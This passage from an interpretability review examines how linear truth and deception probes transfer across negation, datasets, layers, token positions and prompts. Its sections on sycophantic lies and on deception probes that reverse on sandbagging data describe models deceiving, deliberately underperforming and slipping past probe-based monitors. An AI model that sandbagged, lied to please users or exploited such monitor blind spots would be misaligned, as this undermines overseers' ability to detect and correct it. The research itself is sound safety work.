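Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found a clear reversal in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using true and false versions of each fact in both affirmative and negated form. The affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine of −0.415. On held-out facts, the affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.954 on negated statements.

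These figures allow a rough check of the equal-spread calculation. An AUROC of 0.981 corresponds to an SNR of 2.9. If true and false negated statements were as far apart as affirmative ones and had the same spread, the cosine of −0.415 would give the affirmative direction an SNR of −0.415 × 2.9, or −1.2, on negated statements, and an AUROC of 0.19. The measured AUROC of 0.079 corresponds to an SNR of −2.0, so the cosine predicted the reversal but underestimated its size. True and false negated statements were probably further apart than affirmative ones, or less spread out along the probe.

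Vicidomini also found the dominant direction in the differences between true and false versions of the same statement, without using labels for which statements were negated. It had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. A method that picks the largest truth-related direction may therefore pick t_P, which flips on negated statements.

Some apparent reversals are estimation errors. Vicidomini's method leaves the sign of each direction open, so the training examples determine which end means "true". In an earlier experiment with 60 pairs of statements for each kind of fact, drawing new samples hardly changed the absolute cosines between directions but made their signs inconsistent in three of six runs. The signs were least reliable for facts the model had learned poorly. Before calling a weak result a reversal, researchers should retrain the probe on new samples and check that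 the sign persists.

### From reversal to transfer within one model

The balance between t_G and t_P changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on plain statements about the locations of cities, then tested it on negated ones at the same layer. The probes were nearly perfect on plain statements from layer 4, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. They generalised well to negated statements in the middle layers.

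Poulis and colleagues also measured the share of truth-related variance that each of the two directions from Bürger and colleagues explains. If the two directions are perpendicular, these shares are proportional to the directions' squared lengths, so we can use them to estimate a and the cosine.

| Layer | Share explained by t_G | Share explained by t_P | Implied a | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
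| 7 | About 0.10 | About 0.38 | 1.9 | −0.6 |
| 12 | About 0.33 | About 0.33 | 1 | 0 |

By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling. Layer 7 thus resembles the worked example with a complete reversal. Layer 12 resembles the example with chance-level transfer, and it is also where Bürger and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative statements barely separate true negated statements from false ones. A researcher who tests only one layer could find reversal, chance-level transfer or successful transfer, depending on the layer.

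The choice of layer may also partly explain why Bao and colleagues' probes transferred to negations better in some models than in others. They chose the layer with the best class separation in each model, and that layer could come before t_P fades in one model and after it in another.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a transitional stage, and that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity. The first conclusion fits their measurements, but the second needs some qualification, because polarity alone cannot separate true from false when every training statement is affirmative. The early probes more likely capture whether the city and the country match. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France" contain the same matching pair but have opposite truth values, so a feature for matching pairs would behave like t_P. Early layers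 might register the match, and later layers might combine it with "not". One could test this by training a probe on bare pairs such as "Paris, France" and "Paris, Australia" and comparing its direction with t_P.

### Recall, counting and arithmetic

On Poulis and colleagues' harder tasks, the probes fell towards chance accuracy instead of reversing. The simplest counting statements list two cities, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". A model can judge many of them by checking each city separately, but with five cities it has to keep count.

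The counting result in the previous section came from applying a probe trained on two-city lists to five-city lists at layer 25, without retraining. Its AUROC was 0.57, against 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. Its signal-to-noise ratio was 0.25, about a fifth of the other probe's 1.3.

Longer lists also make longer statements, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an effect of statement length. But when they trained a separate probe for each number of cities, performance fell once lists had three cities and changed little with four or five. If statement length were the main cause, we would expect a steadier decline.

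Arithmetic probes transferred better to a new subject than to a harder version of the same task. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest types of city statement. It did much worse on longer equations, and even a probe trained on two operations stayed below an AUROC of 0.65 on equations with three.

The arithmetic failures are weaker evidence that the truth direction changed. When Poulis and colleagues plotted the activations along each task's own probe and the direction of greatest remaining variance, true and false equations separated visibly only when they had one operation. The false answers were also off by no more than 10, so the model could not reject them with a rough estimate. If the model has not worked out whether an equation is correct, its activations contain no truth direction for that equation,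 and the probe's failure does not show that the direction changed.

### Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies

Ying and colleagues built two datasets on which probes trained on their ordinary types of truth did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Probes trained on either dataset scored above 0.95 on held-out examples from that dataset, so the information was linearly available.

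For the sycophancy dataset, Llama-3.3-70B first answered science and mathematics questions without any context. It then answered each question again, this time given an invented biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. Its answers count as lies when it abandoned its original answer to agree with the expert. The honest examples use the same question and biography, but the expert favours the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting agreement. The results were much the same when the data included only questions that the model had first answered correctly.

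The format of the answers could still account for some of the failure. The model replies with a sentence such as "I believe the best answer is (D)", whose truth depends on the question, while most of the training examples state a fact outright. Ying and colleagues' comparison of base and chat models helps here, because both are tested on the same kind of data. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had the following AUROCs on sycophantic lies:

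| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The chat versions lost about half to two thirds of the base versions' SNR. These probes had a stronger penalty on large weights than those in the main experiment, so the 0.62 is not directly comparable with the 0.55. Format may explain why even the base models stayed below 0.75, but it does not readily explain the further drop in the chat models. Ying and colleagues suggest that further training pushes sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, and that this might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The measurements support the change in geometry but do not show that it causes the greater sycophancy.

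The expectation-inverted dataset uses an unusual definition of a lie. Its prompt is "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed by a true or false statement. Because a false statement follows the instruction, Ying and colleagues label it honest and label a true statement a lie. A probe that tracked literal truth regardless of the prompt should therefore have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked honesty in this sense should have an AUROC near 1. The observed AUROC was about 0.55, which is not close to either value.

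A probe trained on the expectation-inverted statements reversed on the ordinary types of truth, with an AUROC of about 0.28. This reversal comes partly from the choice of labels. Labelling the same training statements by literal truth flips the probe's sign and raises its AUROC to 0.72, which is moderately successful transfer. The probe apparently learned something about literal truth that carried over to normal prompts. Relabelling does not help when the probe is trained on the ordinary types and tested on the expectation-inverted statements, where AUROC would fall from 0.55 to 0.45. Transfer between these two kinds of data is therefore strongly asymmetric, which a single cosine between the two probes could not reveal.

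### Deception probes that reverse between datasets

In 2026 an independent researcher posted a study of deception probes to an online forum. The study used three datasets released by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation: role-play dialogues, insider-trading scenarios and cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Llama-3.3-70B generated all the responses. The researcher ran the text through five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and trained logistic-regression probes on activations taken about a quarter of the way through each model.

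On held-out examples from the training dataset, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Over 30 transfers between datasets, the average was 0.468, which is near chance, but the transfers from role-play to sandbagging were clear reversals in all five models.

| Model | Role-play probe on sandbagging (AUROC) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 |
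| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 |

The other 25 transfers average 0.52. The reversals are far too large to be sampling noise in the test data, since the standard errors were at most 0.016. A monitor using one of these reversed probes would rank most deceptive sandbagging responses below honest ones.

It is less clear that deception itself points the opposite way in the two datasets. The role-play data are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. Probes trained on sandbagging had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on held-out examples even in the smallest model, which suggests they could rely on some simple feature of the text. If such a feature was associated with deception in one dataset and honesty in the other, a probe that used it would reverse. The agreement between the five models doesn't rule this out, because they were all given the same responses.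 A useful control would be to train a text-only classifier on the role-play data and see whether it reverses too.

The small models were also processing deceptive responses from another model and had no reason to deceive themselves, so the results do not show that a probe would reverse in the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the responses. In that model, Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary truth transferred to some of the deception benchmarks.

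### Accuracy lost to the threshold

Bürger and colleagues found that different kinds of statement also need different thresholds, even along t_G. Affirmative and negated statements had slightly different midpoints. Scores also shrank as statements got longer. The squared score fell roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, although this estimate came from one small, noisy dataset.

They built a classifier that corrects for both effects. It fits a logistic regression to the score along t_G, multiplied by the square root of the number of tokens, and a second score for whether the statement is affirmative or negated. On new topics, its accuracy was 94 per cent, about the same as that of ordinary logistic regression on the full activations. On "and" and "or" statements, its accuracy was 75 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for ordinary logistic regression.

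The difference was much larger on lies that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct told in role-play scenarios, for example as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. The new classifier correctly classified 95 per cent of the unambiguous replies, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression. Logistic regression recognised 91 per cent of the truthful replies but only 57 per cent of the lies, and its accuracy on lies varied by 26 points between training runs.

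A misplaced threshold, which such lopsided errors suggest, can explain only a small part of the gap. If the scores are Gaussian with equal variance in both classes, rates of 91 and 57 per cent correspond to an AUROC of about 0.86, and moving the threshold to the midpoint would raise accuracy only from about 75 to 78 per cent. The new classifier's rates of 99 and 90 per cent correspond to an AUROC above 0.99, so most of its advantage comes from ranking the replies better.

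Tsatsos's harmful-request probes are a cleaner example of accuracy falling while AUROC hardly changes. When moved to distilled models, they flagged many more benign prompts. Truth probes probably fail this way more often than published results suggest. Marks and Tegmark centred each dataset, and Poulis and colleagues and Ying and colleagues reported AUROC, so a misplaced threshold would hardly affect their results.

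### High cosine with poor transfer

When researchers measured the cosine for truth probes that transferred badly, it was mostly low or negative. Poor transfer with a high cosine is possible in theory, as in the noisy-coordinate example, but only under fairly extreme conditions. Suppose the target's own probe has an SNR of 4 and the frozen probe has a cosine of 0.9 with it. For AUROC to fall to 0.6, the within-class standard deviation must be about 23 times as large in the direction where the two probes differ as it is along the target's own probe.

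Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a ratio of 23 is possible. But the noisy direction must also vary much less in the source, or logistic regression would have learned to give it little weight. A difference-of-means probe doesn't reduce the weight of noisy directions, but if the cosine is high, the target's own difference-of-means probe may well pick up the same noise and do badly too. A change of format could meet these conditions if it adds noise to a direction that previously had little.

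No published study of truth probes seems to document a clear case of probes that have high cosine similarity but transfer poorly. Ying and colleagues' most striking mismatches between cosine and transfer all involve cosines near zero. In Azizian and colleagues' data, the two probes with the highest cosine also transferred well. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports a correlation of 0.86 between cosine and transfer AUROC, but from only six transfers, all with low cosines. Outside the study of truth, *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) finds high cosines between probes within benchmarks, moderate cosines across benchmarks, and strong transfer.

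The measured cases of high cosine similarity with poor transfer come from steering experiments, where success also depends on later layers. For the function vectors described earlier, *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports this mismatch at rates from 34.9 per cent in instruction-tuned Gemma to 77.6 per cent in base Mistral.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports 1,176 measurements, across four models, of how steering one behaviour affects another. The cosine between the two steering vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect, and the correlation between their absolute values was 0.04. The cosine therefore gave some indication of whether steering would increase or decrease the other behaviour, but almost no indication of how much.

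## Probes trained at one layer and tested at another

Most transfer tests so far applied a truth probe to new kinds of statement. A researcher can instead keep the kind of statement fixed and change only the layer, so differences in wording or labelling cannot explain a failure.

### The layer transfer matrix

The full version of this test trains one probe at each layer and applies every probe at every layer. For a model with 32 layers, this gives a 32-by-32 matrix of AUROCs, with training layers as rows and test layers as columns. Each diagonal cell shows a probe's result at its own layer and is the benchmark for the other cells in its column. Once a researcher has stored the activations, computing the whole matrix takes little more compute than computing the diagonal.

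The method comes from neuroscience. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, describe how to train a decoder on brain recordings from one moment after a stimulus and test it at every other moment. In one example, people heard four identical sounds and then a fifth that was either the same or different. Decoders could classify the fifth sound from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after it, but each one worked only close to the moment it was trained on. In a matrix of training times against testing times, the successful results formed a narrow diagonal, which indicates a series of different activity patterns. A later brain response, to rare melodies, produced a square block. A decoder trained at any moment in that period worked throughout it, so the pattern was stable. Ordinary decoding trains and tests at the same moment, which covers only the diagonal,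 so it cannot distinguish these two cases.

Scores below chance indicate a reversal. In *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds*, a decoder trained at 114 milliseconds had an AUROC of 0.707 when tested at the same time and 0.343 when tested at 200 milliseconds. If a single pattern had shrunk to nothing and returned with the opposite sign, no decoder would have worked at some moment in between. Decoders trained in between did work, so the study concludes that the reversal was only partial. The same check applies to layers, except that a single layer could flip the sign in one step, leaving no layer in between where probes fail.

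King and Dehaene recommend AUROC over accuracy for these matrices, because a transferred decoder may put every example in the same class.

### Why an early probe can keep working as the cosine falls

In a residual stream, the class-mean difference at a later layer equals the earlier one plus whatever the layers in between have added. Write δ for the early difference and η for the addition, and suppose that η is perpendicular to δ and that the within-class spread is σ in every direction at both layers. The difference-of-means probes are then δ and δ + η, and with r = ‖η‖/‖δ‖ their cosine is

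cos = 1/√(1 + r²)

The early probe's SNR at the later layer is

δ·(δ + η) / (‖δ‖σ) = ‖δ‖/σ

which is the same as at its own layer, however large η is. The later probe's SNR at the early layer is

(δ + η)·δ / (‖δ + η‖σ) = (‖δ‖/σ) × cos

so it falls in proportion to the cosine. The table uses δ = (1, 0), an addition of (0, r) and a σ of 0.25.

| Added by later layers | Cosine | Early probe at the later layer (AUROC) | Later probe at the early layer (AUROC) |
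|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.998 | 0.977 |
| (0, 3) | 0.32 | 0.998 | 0.814 |
| (0, 10) | 0.10 | 0.998 | 0.611 |

The later probe does badly at the early layer because it puts most of its weight on the second coordinate, which contains only noise there. The early probe gives that coordinate no weight, so the component added at the later layer cannot affect it. If later layers keep adding new components, the matrix will show high accuracy for probes moved to later layers and declining accuracy for probes moved to earlier ones.

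As in the earlier equal-spread case, each probe's SNR at the other layer is the best SNR available there multiplied by the cosine. With an addition of (0, 3), each probe reaches 32 per cent of that best SNR. The early probe has a higher SNR at the later layer than the later probe has at the early layer, because the best SNR is 12.6 at the later layer but only 4 at the early one.

A later layer may spoil early-to-late transfer by overwriting the early signal. If it adds (−1, 3) instead of (0, 3), the early probe falls to chance, and if it adds (−2, 3), the probe's predictions reverse. Later layers may also write unrelated information along the early probe's direction. If that raises the within-class spread along this direction from 0.25 to 1, the SNR falls from 4 to 1 and AUROC falls to 0.76.

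An increase in activation scale between layers can lower a probe's accuracy without changing its AUROC. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, found that activation vectors grow longer on average with depth in the Pythia models. Suppose the two classes have average projections of 1 and 2 on the early probe, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the threshold is 1.5. Accuracy is 97.7 per cent. If a later layer doubles every projection, the averages become 2 and 4 and the standard deviation 0.5. AUROC is still 0.998, but most negative examples now lie above the threshold and accuracy drops to 58 per cent. Centring each layer on its own mean corrects this when the classes are balanced, as it does for displaced means.

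### Asymmetry without any rotation

An asymmetric matrix does not by itself show that layers have added new components. Neuroscientists had noticed that decoders often transfer better in one direction than in the other. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, showed by simulation that a difference in noise is enough to cause this. They simulated two datasets with the same underlying pattern in 900 brain locations and varied the noise. Decoders trained on the noisier dataset and tested on the cleaner one did better than those trained and tested the other way round, by more than 10 percentage points at some settings.

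King and Dehaene state the opposite, that training on cleaner data and testing on noisier data works better. A short calculation for difference-of-means probes supports van den Hurk and Op de Beeck. Let s_A and s_B be the best SNRs on datasets A and B, and let the true direction be the same in both. A probe estimated from n examples per class in d dimensions contains random error, so its cosine with the true direction is about s_A/√(s_A² + 2d/n). Its SNR on B is therefore about

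s_A s_B / √(s_A² + 2d/n)

Going from B to A changes only the denominator, which now contains s_B. The result is larger when the source has the lower SNR. With 900 locations, 16 examples per class and noise levels at which van den Hurk and Op de Beeck report a gap of more than 10 points, the formula gives accuracies of about 80 and 72 per cent. This gap of about 8 points is close to theirs, considering that they used other types of classifier.

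The formula also supports part of King and Dehaene's claim. For a fixed target layer, a cleaner source layer always gives a better probe, which may even outperform the probe trained on the target layer itself. This doesn't determine which direction of transfer works better, because swapping source and target changes the difficulty of the test as well as the quality of the probe.

Comparing a transferred probe with the target layer's own probe distinguishes the two explanations for an asymmetric matrix. If the direction is constant and only the noise changes, a late probe does about as well at an early layer as the early layer's own probe. If later layers have added new components, the late probe does worse, as in the example where it scored 0.814 and the early layer's own probe scored 0.998. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) reports that probes transferred better to later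 layers than to earlier ones, but accuracy also rose with depth overall, so that pattern alone fits either explanation.

Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck also simulated a case much like the residual stream, in which the informative locations of one dataset were a subset of the other's. Transfer was better from the subset to the larger set, even with equal noise. They cite an earlier brain-imaging study by Eger and colleagues, in which decoders for number transferred from digits to dots but not the reverse. Eger and colleagues inferred that only some of the neurons that respond to quantities of dots also respond to digits, but a difference in noise could have produced the same result.

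### A preference probe with an early and a late block

Gilg and colleagues give both a cosine matrix and a transfer matrix for the same probes, so the two criteria can be compared. Their preference probes for Gemma-3-27B cover 20 layers, from layer 2 to layer 59. Because preference is a matter of degree, they measured transfer as the correlation between a frozen probe's predictions and the preferences for held-out tasks.

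| | Layers 2 to 17 | Layers 29 to 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation at the probe's own layer | About 0.6 at layer 2, then rising | Peak of about 0.83, then a slight decline |
| Cosine with probes in the same block | Loosely aligned | At least 0.5, and at least 0.8 for neighbouring layers |
| Cosine with probes in the other block | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Transfer to the other block | Poor | Poor |

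Probes trained at one layer in the late block and tested at another did almost as well as the test layer's own probe, so directions in this block can differ considerably and still predict almost equally well.

The poor transfer from early to late layers is more informative than the poor transfer from late to early. Later layers must have overwritten the signal the early probes used or obscured it with other variation. If they had only added components perpendicular to the probe directions, the early probes would have kept their performance. Shifted means and growing scale cannot explain the failure either, because a correlation does not change when all scores shift by the same amount or grow by the same factor. The early probes may also have relied more on a task's subject than on the model's attitude to it, since preferences are partly predictable from the subject.

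Gilg and colleagues describe the preference vector as a single axis that is stable across most of the network. Their matrices support this for layers 26 and above, a little over half of the model, but not for the early layers, where preferences can already be read along different directions.

The late block also extends past the layers where the model seems to use the information, so a frozen probe can keep reading a signal after the model has stopped using it. Gilg and colleagues asked the model to choose between two tasks, then replaced the activation at the end of the user's message with one from a prompt that listed the tasks in the opposite order. Doing this at any single layer from 28 to 34 reversed the choice more than half the time. From layer 35 onward, it almost never did, although probes could still read the preference there.

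### Late probes that label everything the same

Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, applied King and Dehaene's method to Greek, where the subject of a clause can come before or after the verb without changing the meaning. They trained probes on three language models to tell the usual word order from the alternative, using 128 sentences in the main experiment. In Llama-Krikri-8B, probes trained at roughly layers 5 to 19 worked at one another's layers, but a probe trained on layers 20 to 31 together had an AUROC below 0.5 at earlier layers.

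Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that late layers recode word order towards the usual form. Their main evidence is that, at early layers, the late probe labelled 99.3 per cent of the sentences with the alternative order as having the usual order. But it also gave that label to 98.0 per cent of the sentences that did have the usual order. These figures mostly reflect a misplaced threshold, which growing scale or shifted means could produce. The AUROC below 0.5 and a change of sign in the probe weights around layer 22 are better evidence of a reversal, though the late probe was weak, since AUROC falls towards chance in the final layers.

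Their result also provides little evidence about directions in the residual stream, because they trained the probes on only four statistics of each sentence's activations (the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis). The relationship between variance and word order could reverse without any concept direction changing sign.

### Angles between truth directions at different layers

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports the cosines between truth probes from different layers, but does not test probes trained at one layer on another layer without retraining them. Its transfer tests are between tasks at the same layer, including the one in which early-layer probes reversed on negated statements.

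On the simpler statements about cities, the cosine matrix for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changes sharply in the middle layers. Probes from early layers point in different directions, while those from late layers point in similar ones. Poulis and colleagues interpret this as convergence on a more stable truth direction. The convergence is weaker for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists. Part of that difference could be noise. Probes on several of those tasks separate true from false poorly even at their own layer, and poorly estimated directions have low cosines.

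We should expect some of the similarity between directions in late layers because each layer adds a vector to the sum of the earlier ones. Suppose each layer adds a component to the class-mean difference, and these components have equal length and are perpendicular to all earlier ones. The cosine between layers i and j, with i the earlier, is then √(i/j). It is 0.71 for layers 2 and 4 and 0.97 for layers 28 and 30, even though layers 29 and 30 add as much as layers 3 and 4. But steady accumulation would produce a gradual change, so the sharp transition that Poulis and colleagues found suggests that something particular happens in the middle layers.

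The missing transfer matrix could show whether early truth probes become useless in later layers or merely incomplete. If an early probe keeps its AUROC in late layers despite a low cosine similarity to the late probes, the later layers have added to the early signal; if its AUROC falls to chance, they have replaced it. The test would need separate runs on affirmative and negated statements, because the early probes work on only one of the two.

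Lawson and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on how many layers a direction stays active for. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations from all layers of a model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They expected a direction to become active at some layer and remain active afterwards. But for a single token, many directions were active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. Larger models had more directions active at several layers.

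The earlier signals may still be present in later layers even though the autoencoder no longer detects them. Unlike a linear probe, the autoencoder used only the strongest directions for each activation, 32 in the main experiments, so a signal could remain at full strength and still drop out once later layers had added 32 stronger ones.

### Rotation across 29 models

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured how far concept directions rotate with depth in 29 base models of up to 14 billion parameters. He used 17 concepts, including sentiment, deception, negation and certainty, each with about 250 pairs of sentences. At every layer he computed the difference between the class means at the final token. He then divided each model's layers into segments around the peaks in class separation and took the cosine between the directions at the start and end of each segment.

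The cosine averaged 0.285 over the 493 combinations of model and concept. It was below 0.5 in 91.5 per cent of the combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4 per cent. To check how much sampling noise contributed to these low values, Henry split the sentence pairs in half and estimated the same direction from each half at the layer with the greatest separation. The two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970 in seven models, but only 0.760 in an eighth model, Gemma-2-2B.

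The comparison between 0.285 and 0.970 somewhat exaggerates the rotation, as Henry acknowledges. Directions are easiest to estimate where the classes are furthest apart, but each segment begins where they are closer together. Because the segments cover the whole model, one segment in every combination starts at the first layer, where the final token's representation contains little information from the rest of the sentence. Noise is still unlikely to explain the whole gap. If noise alone reduced a constant direction's cosine to 0.285, the average cosine between the two half-sample estimates at the start of the segments would have to be below about 0.1.

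The exact figure also depends on how finely the method divides the layers, since a direction has fewer layers in which to rotate when the segments are narrow. Weighting every segment equally, instead of every combination of model and concept, raises the mean to 0.342. Henry also uses absolute values, so a complete reversal would count as no rotation.

Henry originally argued that a direction settles at the end of a segment and that this makes the next layer, which he calls the handoff layer, an especially good place to take a probe from. He tested this by removing the component along a direction from every activation at a layer (ablation) and measuring how much class separation remained at the final layer.

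| Comparison | Handoff layers did better |
|---|---|
| Against the layers with the greatest separation | 341 of 493 (69.2%) |
| Against one control layer, matched in depth to the shallowest handoff layer | 361 of 382 (94.5%) |
| Against one depth-matched control layer for each handoff layer | 263 of 493 (53.3%) |

The original comparison was unfair because it compared ablating several handoff layers, some of them much deeper, with ablating a single control layer. With equal numbers of layers at matched depths, the handoff layers' advantage was indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.456). Henry withdrew the claim and now attributes most of the original advantage to depth, because removing a direction later leaves the model fewer layers in which to restore the separation.

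The evidence that directions settle is limited to comparisons between adjacent layers. When a segment ended before the final layer, the direction at its end had an average cosine of 0.828 with the direction one layer later. Henry did not measure whether the direction persists to the end of the model.

We can't tell from these cosines whether a frozen probe would have failed. Henry's average of 0.285 is slightly below the 0.32 in the worked example, where the early probe performed just as well at the later layer but the later probe performed much worse at the early one. One could test this on the same sentence pairs by applying each segment's starting direction at its last layer and checking which of Henry's rotations reduce AUROC.

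### Transfer after a learned alignment

These tests all apply the probe's weights directly, but another approach first learns a map from one layer's activations to another's and then applies the probe to the mapped activations. The best-known example uses the model's own output step, which converts the final residual-stream vector into a score for each vocabulary word. Applying that step to an earlier layer without a learned map is called the logit lens. It is a frozen transfer test with the last layer as the source.

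In 2023, Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens because the coordinates of the residual stream change with depth. As Lawson and colleagues describe it, the tuned lens learns a matrix W and a vector c for each layer and replaces the activation x with

x + Wx + c

before the output step. Training chooses W and c so that the resulting word probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. If W and c are zero, the tuned lens reduces to the logit lens.

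A learned map changes what a successful transfer means. If the map is Ax + c, the probe's score becomes

w·(Ax + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·x + (w·c + b)

so the test really applies a different probe, with weights Aᵀw. If A is flexible enough and training uses the concept's labels, this is equivalent to training a new probe. If training uses only unlabelled activations, success shows that the two layers carry related information, but not that the direction w has stayed the same.

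In the two-dimensional example, the later probe had an AUROC of 0.814 at the early layer. Suppose we fit the best linear map from early to later activations, using balanced classes but no labels. The map leaves the first coordinate unchanged and predicts the later second coordinate as the early second coordinate plus 2.4 times the first, plus a constant. In early coordinates, the later probe then changes from (1, 3) to (8.2, 3). Its AUROC rises to 0.996, and its cosine with the early probe rises from 0.32 to 0.94. The aligned test therefore shows that the early layer contains nearly all the information the later probe needs, even though the direction changed between layers, as the direct test correctly showed.

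Aligning activations before moving a probe is optional between layers of one model but generally necessary between separately trained models, whose coordinates arise independently. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that, under standard conditions, if two models have the same number of dimensions at the final layer and give identical output scores, an invertible linear map connects their final activations. If the output step includes offsets, the map also adds a constant vector. A probe must then change with the coordinates to give each text the same score. Lee and Kondor also moved safety probes from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B after alignment, without using any labels from Mistral-7B.

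Aligned transfer can also use labels to choose the probe. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) tests 42 pairs of models in two ways. The first applies the receiving model's best probe to activations mapped from the other model. The second tries the receiving model's probes from every layer and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on mapped validation data. Both keep the probe weights frozen, but the second is not a fully frozen transfer because it needs labelled examples from the other model to choose the layer.

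## Probes moved to other token positions and prompts

Researchers can also test a probe at its original layer on another token, or on the same statement in a different prompt. A frozen probe returns a score at every position, even where there is nothing to detect.

### Before the last informative word

In the models discussed here, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. "The city of Riga is in" therefore produces the same activations whether the next word is "Latvia" or "Ecuador". If every city appears equally often in true and false statements, the class-mean difference at "in" is zero and every probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 there. A probe's scores there can still be far from the threshold, because the average activation differs from token to token. A monitor that scored one token at a time would then classify unfinished sentences as true or false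 with high confidence.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained a covariance-corrected difference-of-means probe on Llama-3-8B activations at the final tokens of statements about cities, then scored every token. They added conformal prediction, a calibration method that lets the probe abstain when a score is unlike those of either class. The probe still gave confident labels to words such as "the", "city" and "of". In one example, where more text followed the statement, it correctly labelled the statement false at the full stop, with a score of 0.39 on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), but the score was 0.95 at a later question mark.

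Across 16 models and three datasets, probes trained on final tokens did much worse when each statement was judged by its highest-scoring token. Some of that loss comes from the scoring rule, since a single stray score can decide the result. The conformal calibration also assumes that new activations resemble the calibration examples, and this assumption fails when a probe calibrated on full stops is applied to "the".

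Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad avoid most of these errors by training on all the tokens of each statement. Their method treats a token as a positive example only if it scores highly and belongs to the part that determines whether the statement is true, such as "Latvia". It also has a third class, "neither", for statements about invented places, drugs and words. A comparison probe with the same three classes, trained only on final tokens, did worse when scoring whole statements, so the extra tokens seem to matter more than the extra class.

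### The answer inside a longer reply

When a model writes its own answer, the informative words may come well before the end. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, define the exact answer tokens as those whose alteration would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", that is "Hartford". They trained probes to detect a model's errors at several positions and measured AUROC:

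| Where the probe reads | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

For Mistral, the SNR is about twice as high at the exact answer as at the end of the reply, while for Llama on TriviaQA it is nearly the same at both positions.

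At the end of the question, the model has not answered yet, so a probe there can only predict whether the model is likely to get the question right, not detect an error. If the model samples one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, the probe gives both the same score.

Orgad and colleagues trained a separate probe for each position and chose the best layer for each. Their results therefore show how much information a position holds, but not whether one direction works at several positions. Testing that would require a matrix of training and test positions, like the matrix for layers. Even then, a probe trained at the end of the question might succeed at "Hartford" just by detecting which questions are easy. Testing it on correct and incorrect answers to the same question would rule this out.

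### The same statements after a question

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* directly tests whether probes transfer between prompts. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes on bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", and on the same statements in a template that begins "Is the following correct?" and ends "Answer:". They used the activation at the final token of each prompt and applied the bare-statement probes to the templated statements without retraining. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

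| Statements | Cosine between the two probes | Transfer from bare statements to the template |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated facts about cities | Near zero | Sharp losses, but only at certain layers |
| Counting cities | Low, but higher in the last layers | Large losses throughout |
| Arithmetic | Low, but higher in the last layers | Some loss, but no collapse |

Probes for simple facts transferred better than counting probes, even though their cosine similarity was lower. The simple-fact probes were nearly orthogonal but kept working at many layers, while the counting probes transferred badly despite having more similar directions in the last layers.

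Arithmetic appears robust partly because the probe's AUROC was low to begin with. The largest loss was on one-operation equations at layer 12, where the AUROC on bare equations was only about 0.65, so it could fall by no more than 0.15 before reaching chance. The losses on counting may overstate how far the direction moved, because Poulis and colleagues compare each probe with its own result on bare statements instead of with a probe trained on the template. For lists of two cities, the question also made truth readable only at a later layer, so a probe trained on the template would have done worse at some layers too.

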